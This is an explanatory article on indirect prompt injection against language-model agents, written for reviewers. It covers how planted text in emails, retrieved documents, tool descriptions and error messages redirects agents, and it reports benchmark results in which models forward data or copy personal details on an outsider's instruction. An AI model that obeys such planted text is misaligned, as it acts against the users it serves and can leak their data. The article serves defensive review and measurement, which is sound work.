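# Prompt injection through tool outputs and retrieved documents, and how its effects chain and spread

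## How text from tools and documents can act as instructions to a language model

Prompt injection is a security weakness in applications built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These applications give the model a single body of text that combines the developer's instructions with material from other people. If some of that material reads like a command, the model may carry it out. In indirect prompt injection, the command is in a web page, email or document that the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

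Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an everyday example. A user asks an assistant to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor's inquiry but also contains white text, invisible to the user, with instructions to forward confidential messages to an outside address before drafting the replies. Assistants now read email and shop for their users, as MK describes in *Your AI agent will run your errands* (2026). OpenAI counted 10 million users of its two agent products in July 2026, according to InternetUA's *Кількість користувачів агентів OpenAI сягнула 10 мільйонів після запуску ChatGPT Work* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many of them have an agent read their email.

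### What the model receives

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, each stored as a number) and produces new ones one at a time. Its context window is all the text it can read when it produces its next output. The window has a maximum size that covers both input and output, as Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), an account of how OpenAI's coding agent works.

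Text from several people ends up in that window. The developer writes a system prompt, which gives standing instructions about the assistant's purpose and behavior. The user types a request. The application may also use retrieval, searching a document store and adding the best matches to the context window so that the model can answer from a source such as a company's handbook rather than from memory.

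*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses "tool" to mean an operation that software outside the model carries out, such as reading a file, querying a service or sending a message. The model cannot run the operation itself, so it writes a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and supplies values for its arguments. The application reads the call, runs the operation and places the result, called the tool output, in the context window.

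An agent is a language model run in a loop like this, calling tools, reading their results and deciding the next step. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, contrasts agents with a bare model, which takes one input and emits one output. An agent keeps track of its work across many turns and changes things in its environment. The application handles much of that tracking. Bolin explains that in Codex, every request to the model contains the conversation so far, including earlier tool calls and their outputs, and the model works from that text each time.

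### One pass through the agent loop

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, give a notation for the loop. T is the user's task and M is the model. C1, C2 and so on are the tool calls in order, and O1, O2 and so on are their outputs. They leave out the system prompt and tool descriptions, which usually stay the same from step to step.

Bolin's example fits it well. The user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file; that is T. The model answers with a call, C1, for a command that prints the file. The application runs the command and gets back the file's text, O1. It appends both to what the model has already received and queries the model again, so the second call depends on the task and on the first exchange: C2 = M(T, (C1, O1)). After t calls, the rule for the next one is

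C(t+1) = M(T, (C1, O1), ..., (Ct, Ot)).

The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user and requests no further call. That message depends on the same list.

Suppose an outsider plants text in the second output, so that the application receives O2' instead of O2. The first two calls are unaffected because they have already happened. The third becomes C3' = M(T, (C1, O1), (C2, O2')). If C3' differs from the call the model would otherwise have made, the application runs a different operation and probably gets a different output, O3'. The fourth call then depends on three altered terms, O2', C3' and O3'. The outsider wrote only O2'. The other two came from the agent's own actions, and to the model they look like its own earlier work.

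The model may also ignore the planted text and make the third call correctly. But O2' stays in the list from which the model computes the fourth call, the fifth and the final answer. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in one turn, and the model reads the planted text again each time. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it. In an early version, the model wrote a summary of the existing conversation for this purpose. The planted text could therefore shape the summary before being dropped from the context window.

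He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, describe the same loop with probabilities. The model draws its next action from a distribution that depends on the history, so an altered tool output can make some actions more likely without guaranteeing any of them. They also split each call into a function and its arguments, and an outsider may want to change either. Changing the function could turn a request to summarise email into a payment that nobody asked for. Changing the arguments could make the agent publish a summary, as the user wished, but with the outsider's content in it.

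An agent needs to depend on its tools' outputs, because one that ignored them would be useless. He and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to read a web page and then email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it is not. The page legitimately determines who gets the message. If the agent writes to Carol, the page has influenced it in a way the user never authorized. The paper sets aside a harder case, in which the user asks the agent to complete the to-do list in a file that others can edit. Whoever edits the file can then have the agent do anything, without trickery, because the user has handed the decision over. It is useful for a reviewer to distinguish outputs that may inform a decision from outputs that may make it. The formula doesn't make this distinction, because every output enters M in the same way as the task does.

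### Labels that the model learns

Developers mark each message in the context window with a role. Bolin writes that in Codex, the role indicates how much weight the content should have, in the order system, developer, user, assistant. Before the model runs, software joins the messages into one long sequence and separates them with special tokens, which are reserved entries in the model's vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes these role markers as "structural delimiters that the model learns to parse". Any tendency the model has to follow the roles comes from examples in its training, unlike permissions in an operating system, which the machine checks before it lets a program act.

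The variation in role markers shows that they are conventions. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), an experimental study of role labels, reports that different model families write the same role with entirely different token sequences. The open model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) got dedicated markers for tool output only in its latest release. Before that, results were enclosed in ordinary brackets, which software could not mask reliably because brackets merge into hundreds of different vocabulary entries. Vendors also disagree about which role tool output belongs to. In *Handle tool calls*, a page of developer documentation, Anthropic tells programmers to return the result inside a message whose role is "user", and notes that some other companies' interfaces have a separate "tool" or "function" role. Codex puts a description of the working directory and the command shell into a "user"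 message that no user typed.

Software can guarantee which slot in the prompt a piece of text goes into. For example, when a conversation has no system message, the Apertus template writes an empty system block so that user-controlled text can't occupy that slot. But no code checks how the model responds to text in the tool slot. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, an approach that OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes. This training gives the model a tendency to follow the ranking, and the strength of that tendency varies with the text.

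In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how role labels affect models' internal activity. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in five different role labels, one per copy, and trained a simple classifier (a "probe") to tell from that activity which label surrounded a token. Because the copies differed only in their labels, the probe could learn only the label's effect. They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own written reasoning. With correct labels, it assigned the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% for the "reasoning" role. With all labels removed, the average was 83%. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in "user" labels, the same passages averaged 85% for "reasoning" and 2% for "user".

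The style of the text produced the same internal trace as the label, and where the two disagreed, the trace followed the style. These detailed measurements come from one small model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most.

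Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representation. Their own method does not fully support this, because the probe could not have learned to recognise the role labels on identical text if the labels left no trace. The labels are one cue among several, and an outsider controls the others. A good test result is also hard to interpret, because a model may resist planted text either because it has correctly identified the source or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Only the first kind of resistance should carry over to new attacks, and Ye and colleagues think that current defences rest mostly on the second.

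### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older weakness. Many websites look up information in a database using commands in the language SQL, and a careless programmer builds those commands by pasting a visitor's input, such as a username, directly into the SQL text. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then make the database delete or reveal its contents. The standard fix is the parameterized query, in which the programmer writes the command with a placeholder and passes the username as a separate value. The database engine then treats that value as a name to look up, whatever it contains.

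On 12 September 2022, Willison pointed out in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) that programmers were building applications on OpenAI's GPT-3 model by pasting strings together in the same way, and proposed the name "prompt injection". The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a text, instead obeyed a directive inside it, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such a trick. Within days, strangers got a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which replied to any mention of remote work, to post absurd messages of their choosing.

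Willison at first hoped for a counterpart to the parameterized query, an interface with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already had two such inputs, and text in the data input could still take it over. Separate inputs don't help if the model treats their contents alike. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that such a solution looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models. In an earlier follow-up, *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison had already reported knowing how to beat SQL injection but having no reliable way to beat prompt injection.

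In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls comparing the two attacks dangerous, because security staff who know SQL injection expect a similar fix for prompt injection. A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. It processes the two differently, and a parameterized query enforces the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model to prefer real instructions, or mark which passages are data, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between the two. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as programmers can mitigate SQL injection.

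On this account, the better analogy is the "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its powers for that party's benefit. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He concludes that designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and that a language model may be the wrong component for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

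The argument is persuasive about the remedy, but the old comparison with SQL injection still holds for the cause, since both weaknesses begin when a programmer joins trusted and untrusted text into one string. The statement that a model makes no distinction at all is slightly too strong, because the probes of Ye and colleagues detected a trace of the labels. But a change of style can override that trace, so it doesn't provide the assurance that a database engine does, and a reviewer should not treat a vendor's labelled message format as a parameterized query.

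### Direct injection, indirect injection and their neighbours

In the direct attacks of September 2022, the person who wrote the hostile text also submitted it to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described how an outsider can instead place instructions in material that an application is likely to retrieve, and so affect other people's sessions without interacting with the application directly. They called this indirect prompt injection and compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. They demonstrated it on test applications built on GPT-4 and on public products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. A Bing Chat sidebar in the Edge browser could read the user's open page, and even text on that page that the user could not see affected the model.

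The distinction between direct and indirect injection matters for defence because the adversary is different in each. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* treats the two as separate threat models. In direct injection, the user is the adversary, and the operator can throttle or ban the account. In indirect injection, the user is trusted and the hostile text arrives in third-party content, so banning the account would punish the person being attacked.

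Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A user who jailbreaks a model tries to bypass its own rules and get an answer that the developer has trained it to refuse, typically by inventing a fictional scene in which the restrictions do not apply. Prompt injection instead undermines the authority of whoever gave the model its task. The planted request may be ordinary, such as forwarding an email, and wrong only because it comes from someone without the authority to make it. The categories overlap, and usage differs. Anthropic treats jailbreaks and direct injection as one threat model, while Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as injection only when the user's text imitates a more privileged role.

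False content is a different problem from injected instructions. If a web page gives the wrong opening hours and the assistant repeats them, the assistant has made a factual error, but no one has redirected it. Greshake and colleagues noted that, without any adversarial prompting, search chatbots had already made factual mistakes and, in one incident, cited one another's misinformation. A filter that looks for commands will not catch such errors, and an assistant that never follows instructions in documents can still repeat their false claims.

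A false statement about procedure can work as an instruction, so the line between the two is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Dong and colleagues gave models the ordinary task of preparing a product offer, along with an invented customer profile and a memo. The memo falsely claimed that certain personal details were required, but it did not change the task. In 90 of the 120 test sessions, an explicit policy prohibited using those details, and in 40 of those 90 the model copied some of them into its tool call anyway. The researchers captured the proposed calls locally and sent nothing out, so they measured what the models wrote, not an actual leak.

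## Listing the places where outside text enters the context window

A review starts by listing the application's entry points, the routes by which text that an outsider can influence reaches the context window. For each one, the reviewer asks who can write to it, when the model reads it, and whether the application marks where the text came from. An architecture diagram is rarely enough to answer these questions, because it shows which systems are connected but not who can write to them.

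In this invented example, the staff of an equipment supplier use an assistant to read and send mail, search shared documents, and save notes for later sessions. The company's programmers wrote the mail and notes tools, and an outside vendor supplies the document search. The shared documents include a staff handbook, price lists that suppliers update themselves, and a nightly copy of customers' support tickets.

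### Text that tools return

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending agents, treats emails, web pages, retrieved passages, shared documents, database records and stored notes from outside the application as untrusted, even when a legitimate tool returns them. The company assistant's mail tool may log in securely and return exactly what the mail server holds, but neither fact establishes who wrote the message. The list is a usable start, but the study excludes malicious tool definitions, so a reviewer who treated the list as complete would miss that entry point.

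Email is the easiest route for an outsider, who needs only the target's address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts the EchoLeak case, in which Aim Security showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose other data from the victim's organisation. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, but both recorded that it required no user interaction. Microsoft fixed it and reported no known exploitation against customers. A related demonstration, ShadowLeak, used visually hidden text in an email to redirect ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail.

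The assistant may also read outside text when no user is present. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an injection may work without any direct input from the user. If the company assistant sorted new mail overnight, the "when" column of the inventory would have to include that.

The same questions apply to other sources, even where the text looks technical. A database record may contain whatever a customer typed into a web form. A coding agent reads comments in third-party library files, and it may read issue reports, which anyone with an account can file on many public projects. Stored memory belongs on the list because the agent may have copied outside text into it, which a later session would read as the agent's own notes. Messages from other agents also belong on the list, since those agents may have read hostile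 text.

### How retrieval selects a document nobody opened

An assistant usually opens mail by date and web pages by address. It finds shared documents by similarity. The application first turns each stored text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the application computes an embedding for that as well. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a stored text Tᵢ for a question Q as

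S(Q, Tᵢ) = sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(Tᵢ)),

where f_Q and f_T are the models that compute embeddings for questions and texts. They may be the same model. A common choice for sim is cosine similarity, which for two lists u and v is

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is higher the closer the two lists are in direction. The application places the K highest-scoring texts in the context window.

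Suppose a clerk asks the company assistant how to claim travel costs. K is 2, and the best scores are 0.81 for a handbook page and 0.74 for an old memo. If a supplier adds a file that scores 0.78, it replaces the memo, even if nobody at the company has opened the file or knows it exists. The formula doesn't account for who wrote a file. Access permissions don't either, because they normally control who may read a file, and the clerk may read this one.

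The text's origin can also get lost at this step. Embedding models limit input length (one common model accepts at most 512 tokens), so developers split long documents into passages. A passage then reaches the language model without its file name or author unless developers attach that information.

Planting a text doesn't ensure that the model will read it. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested 11 standard document collections, retrieving the top five results for each question. When they added hostile instructions without regard to what users would ask, natural questions never retrieved them. When they tuned the text for retrieval, it reached the top results nearly every time across eight embedding models, at a cost as low as $0.21 per targeted question. The defences they tried did not reliably keep it out. A casual attempt may therefore fail, but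 a reviewer can't count on the ranking to screen out a deliberate one.

Chang and colleagues also criticise earlier experiments for assuming that the hostile text will be retrieved, for example by putting it in the newest email and having the user ask about the newest email. The criticism is fair for document search, but an assistant whose job is to read new mail routinely opens the newest email. The mailbox therefore needs a separate entry in the inventory, even if the application also searches old messages by similarity.

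### Planted falsehoods

A document store can also carry planted false statements, which Zou and colleagues studied in 2024. They chose questions and wrong answers, such as naming Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, and added texts supporting the wrong answers to large collections. The retriever had to select each text for its question, and the model had to give the wrong answer after reading it. With five planted texts per question, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on one collection of about 2.7 million texts.

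A large collection offers little protection because the model reads only the few top-ranked texts. This also limits the method, which works only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the texts retrieved, as *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark of 13 poisoning methods and seven defences, combined defences did better than single ones but still left some risk. In *ShieldRAG* (2026), Wei, Hu and colleagues add that most defences target one poisoning method and remain vulnerable when an attacker mixes several.

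The same source can carry both injected instructions and false information, and the reviewer has to look for different consequences from each. An injected instruction in a supplier's price list might make the company assistant send mail that nobody requested. A false bank account number in the same list could misdirect a payment when a clerk asks the assistant for the number. The inventory should therefore note which decisions rely on each source and which tools the model can use after reading it.

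### Tool descriptions and the Model Context Protocol

Before the agent calls anything, the application places each tool's name, description and list of parameters in the context window so that the model can choose among the tools. If another company supplies a tool, that company usually writes the description.

Many applications connect such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, and it creates a separate client to communicate with each server. When MCP's maintainers released the current version in July, they reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

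*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) traces what happens after a user adds a server. The host fetches the server's tool descriptions and sends them to the model with the system prompt, the user's request and the earlier conversation. The model uses the descriptions to select a tool and fill in its parameters. In the current Model Context Protocol (2026) architecture, clients maintain security boundaries between servers, while the host combines the context the clients supply. The boundaries can keep one server from reading another's connection, but they do not separate the servers' texts once the model reads them together.

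*MCPTox* (2025) calls malicious instructions in a tool's description "tool poisoning". The model reads them while deciding what to do, so they can affect the agent even if it never calls the poisoned tool. A reviewer who examines only tool outputs would miss them.

Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six public registries, the directories where users look for tools. Among servers from the registries that only link to them, their scanner found 18 with suspicious descriptions and 833 with exploitable faults in their code. Descriptions that the scanner could recognise as suspicious therefore seem rare. The registries' weak checks are more worrying, because some listings exposed owners' access tokens, and an outsider could sometimes take over a server by claiming an account name its owner had abandoned. A harmless description can then change after a company has approved it, because the hosts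 Li and Gao studied fetched the latest version when they restarted. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification for tools, also allows a server's list of tools to change over time, so one inspection at installation is not enough.

Servers can attach annotations to their tools, such as that a tool only reads data or that it reaches external systems. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers advised treating whatever counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content. They also warned that annotations don't make a model resist injection. Even an accurate annotation describes only the tool, while the risk comes from whoever wrote the email or record that the tool returns.

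In March, the maintainers were still discussing whether tool responses should carry such labels too. The July specification lets a server label a piece of content with its intended audience, priority and modification time, none of which identifies the author. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) also assume that tool outputs carry no built-in proof of origin in *Agent Smith in Action*, a study of 10,121 MCP servers. If the model or the application's code needs to identify who wrote something, the application has to add that information.

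The specification also allows results to contain images and audio. Text inside an image can influence a model that reads images, and a filter that searches only text would miss it. Error messages are another entry point. The specification recommends passing a tool's errors to the model so it can correct its call and try again. An error message often repeats the value that caused it, so if an outsider supplied that value, their text reaches the model in a message the developer expects it to act on.

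### The company assistant's entry points

The table shows the answers to the three questions for the company assistant, which is an invented design. A reviewer of a real application would check each answer in the code and access settings.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | When the model reads it | Does the application mark its origin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail | Anyone who has an employee's address | When a user asks about mail | Shows the sender's address, but not whether the sender is outside the company |
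| Pictures and attachments in mail | Anyone who can send mail | When the assistant opens the message | No separate mark |
| Shared documents | Staff, suppliers with editing rights, and customers through support tickets | When a passage scores among the K best for a question | Shows the file name, but not the author |
| Saved notes | The assistant, which may copy text from any other row | At the start of later sessions | No; they look like the assistant's own work |
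| Description of the document search tool | The vendor, or anyone who takes over its server | With every request, before any tool call | Shows the server's name |
| Error messages | The tool's programmer, plus the author of any text the error repeats | After a failed call | Marked as an error, but without the author of the repeated text |
| Text that a user pastes into a request | Whoever wrote the original | Immediately | No; it appears as the user's own words |

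The shared documents are the easiest row to get wrong. Suppliers edit some of the files, and the ticket export contains text from customers who never log in. A reviewer may still mark the store "internal" because it is on the company's own system and only employees can search it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives support tickets and product reviews as examples of legitimate channels through which an attacker can add text to a company's document store. One such document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, and a filter that checks only what users type will never examine it. A reviewer therefore needs to ask who can cause text to appear in an internal store, since that group may be much larger than the people with accounts.

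The tool for sending mail belongs on the list because it returns a result after each attempt, and a failed delivery can bring back wording from the recipient's mail server. A reviewer might miss this because the tool's main purpose is to send text out. Notes can also contain outside text, even though only the assistant writes them, because the assistant may draw on whatever it was reading at the time. The last row shows that text from a trusted user is not always trustworthy, since an employee who pastes in a customer's letter has not vouched for every sentence of it.

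### How common planted text is on the open web

The company assistant does not browse the web, but many agents do, and web pages are the only entry point for which researchers have published large counts. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 known injection phrasings. After checking the matches to exclude tutorials and articles about prompt injection, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages at 285 sites, or about eight pages per million.

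The sites' own operators wrote about 81% of these instructions, while comments and other user posts contributed fewer than 2%. More than half of the operators' instructions were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before the page. An agent that reads only page text would never receive them.

Khodayari and colleagues then used two search services for internet-connected servers to find more cases, which brought the total to 15,387. Most were meant to disrupt automated readers, typically by making a model produce junk. Thousands were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material or to expose AI visitors, and 1,521 promoted a product, source, review or job candidate. Another 157 contained destructive commands, and 13 were attempts to get confidential information. These last two groups, about 1% of the total, were aimed mainly at customer-support agents, which may have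 access to user data and internal systems.

Google published its own study in April 2026, also using Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion pages. It searched for known patterns, had its Gemini model classify the intent of the matches, and had people check the results. It mostly found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. It also found a few attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a reader's files, which it thought unlikely to succeed.

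Google's often-repeated figure of a 32% rise between November 2025 and February 2026 covers only the malicious category. Google gave no counts, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The figure is evidence of growing interest, but a reviewer can't use it to estimate how likely an agent is to meet a malicious page.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's work with a report by the security company Forcepoint. Neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint thought that templates shared across several domains suggested organised tooling. The counts by Khodayari and colleagues only partly support this. They found that 54 templates covered 95% of cases, but one of the most common appeared 1,463 times on two sites, which looks like an operator repeating a line on every page. Another appeared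 about once on each of 1,018 sites, which fits shared tooling better, though people copying the line from one another could also produce that pattern.

These web counts are all minimums, because keyword searches miss unfamiliar wording and other languages, Common Crawl omits most pages behind a login, and a site can show hostile text only to AI agents. The counts are also weak evidence about mailboxes and shared drives, since someone sending an email can choose which company receives it, while a web page reaches only the agents that visit it.

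About 87% of the instructions planted in these pages were invisible to human visitors, because they were in parts of the page that browsers don't display or were hidden by the page's styling. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained planted instructions in that copy.

The form in which a page reaches the model also matters. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different planted instructions, and gave them each page in four forms. The models followed the instructions in 3.9% of trials with plain text and 1.1% with HTML. Converting a page to plain text can keep hidden words while removing the code that shows they were hidden. However, part of the difference arose because about a fifth of the HTML trials ended in errors, mostly when the page was too long for the model. The test involved no tools, so it measured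 altered summaries rather than harmful actions. For a browsing agent, the inventory should record what the page converter keeps and discards, as well as which sites the agent visits.

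## Measuring how often a model follows injected instructions

The attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which a model carries out an injected instruction. It depends on the model, the kind of agent, and the attacker's skill and persistence.

### How a test works

The tester gives the agent an ordinary task and plants a second goal in something the agent must read to do it. For the company assistant, the task might be to summarise a supplier's new price list, and the planted goal might be to send a customer's address to an outside mailbox. The tester uses invented customers and a mail tool that records messages without delivering them. After each run, a program searches the recorded messages for the address and compares the summary with the real prices.

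The assistant may finish the summary and ignore the planted goal, which is the desired result. If it pursues the planted goal instead of the summary, the clerk will probably notice that something went wrong. If it does both, the clerk gets a good summary and has no reason to look further. It may also do neither, perhaps because it stops when it meets suspicious text. If a tester counts only successful attacks, an assistant that refuses every task gets a perfect score.

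Yu and colleagues therefore use several measures together. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when it isn't attacked, and utility under attack is the share it completes when it is. They divide the attack success rate by utility under attack and call the ratio risk. Suppose the company's tester runs 200 attacked sessions, in which the assistant completes 150 tasks and carries out the planted goal six times. Utility under attack is 75%, the attack success rate is 3%, and the risk is 3/75, or four successful attacks for every 100 completed tasks. An assistant that completed 25% of its tasks and obeyed 1% of the attacks would have the same risk but be much less useful, so the two rates need to be read separately.

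The benchmarks InjecAgent and AgentDojo set the pattern for such tests. In both, an agent working in several steps with several tools encounters planted text while carrying out a harmless user request. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks: 40 in an office workspace, 21 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. Its simulated tools give the agent access to email, files and databases, and its checks determine whether the agent executed the injected action or compromised internal data. Researchers still use AgentDojo to compare defences, but its early scores are for models that developers have since replaced. Its standard attacks have been public since 2024, so resisting them is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

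### Current figures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, separates results by type of agent and number of attempts. One set of results comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in which people write planted instructions and try them on leading models. Gray Swan removed duplicate entries and kept 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models. These attacks form a benchmark of 37 scenarios, which Gray Swan created with the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and model developers. The attacks' goals include leaking private data, destroying data and making unintended payments.

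A single attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 about 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.1% against agents that operate a computer through its screen, 0.3% against coding agents and 0.0% against agents that call tools. On the same benchmark, the most resistant model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%.

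Those attacks are a fixed set. For coding and screen control, Anthropic also used an automated attacker called Shade. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it against newer ones. For browsing, Anthropic built 110 environments containing attacks that testers had first developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. It ran each test with and without prompt injection probes, its name for detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1.

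| Agent and attacker | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no detectors | Scenarios with a success, no detectors | With detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Screen control, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browsing, attacks from Opus 4.7 tests | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110, with an added check on tool calls |

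Most of the results in the coding rows come from Claude Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.1. When a classifier for cybersecurity misuse flags a request, Anthropic's system passes it to Opus 4.8, an older model that was more vulnerable to injected instructions. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 itself, and no attack succeeded among those. In the stronger test, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests, again with no successful attacks.

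The two zeros don't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, because the classifier had already removed the ones it rated most suspicious. But a reviewer who sees them can check whether another model ever answers in place of the chosen one, and how that model performs in the same test.

OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol had a robustness score of 99.99% for direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the scores are shares of attempts resisted, the model failed about once in 10,000 direct attempts and almost three times in 100 indirect ones.

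The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks generated by OpenAI's automated attacker, and higher rates in tests of agents and external content. The security company NeuralTrust cites two more scores from the model's system card: 1.000 for connectors (ready-made links to other services) and 0.910 for function calls (the usual way for developers to attach their own tools). The function-call score is more relevant to the company assistant because its programmers wrote its mail tool themselves.

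PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, includes a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on that model. PromptArmor is a security company, so it has an interest in that claim. If it is right, the model's clean results on other benchmarks show only that those tests used weaker attacks.

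### Why the figures don't compare across laboratories

Changing the attacker can reverse which of two models follows injected instructions more often. Against the earlier Shade attacker, Claude Opus 5 obeyed planted text in 2.68% of coding attempts and Fable 5.1 in 9.26%. Against the stronger attacker, the rates were 90.93% and 56.87%. The scenarios and the number of attempts stayed the same, although Fable 5.1 also passed fewer requests to the older model in the second test. If the ranking can reverse within one company's own tests, a small difference between the rates in two companies' system cards is very weak evidence that one model is more resistant.

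Results also depend on where the attacks came from. People who enter a competition tailor their text to the models they are attacking, so those models usually do worse on a benchmark that Gray Swan later builds from the entries. Anthropic therefore reports benchmark results only for models that the competitions did not target. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out some older models that customers may still be using.

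Tests reported under a model's name may also use different safeguards and settings. Gray Swan ran the Claude models with their misuse classifiers on but without the injection detectors. Anthropic understands that it ran other companies' models through public interfaces, which may include extra protection. Settings that look minor can have a large effect. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model write out its reasoning before acting, because the interface now did so by default. In the corrected screen-control results, Opus 5 obeyed 0.18% of injection attempts with this reasoning and 3.57% without it.

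Studies define a successful attack differently. Zhang and colleagues count an attack only if its action takes effect outside the agent, so a harmful call that the application blocks is a failed attack. A tester who counted every harmful call the model proposed would get a higher rate from the same sessions. Gray Swan's shared benchmark removes some of these differences, so its 15-attempt figures can be compared more fairly than figures from separate system cards. A reviewer still needs a test of the actual application, with its own tools, settings and fallback model.

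### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt against the company assistant succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − (0.99)¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At a 0.1% success rate, 100 attempts would give about a 10% chance, and the attacker would need about 1,000 to reach 63%. Sending 1,000 emails costs very little, so even a low success rate may offer little protection.

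Real attempts are not independent. They share a model, often a task and sometimes the same text, so an email that fails once will probably fail again if resent. Tasks also differ in how vulnerable they are. If one in ten of the assistant's tasks gives an attacker a 10% chance per attempt and the other nine give none, the average is still 1%. But an attacker who picks one task at random and tries it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of success, because nine in ten tasks aren't vulnerable.

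Anthropic's first coding test shows this kind of variation. If every attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 tries in every scenario, but nine of the 40 scenarios had no successes. Figures that VentureBeat reports for the older Claude Opus 4.6 follow the same pattern. In a screen-control test without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, with a 17.8% chance each, that rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

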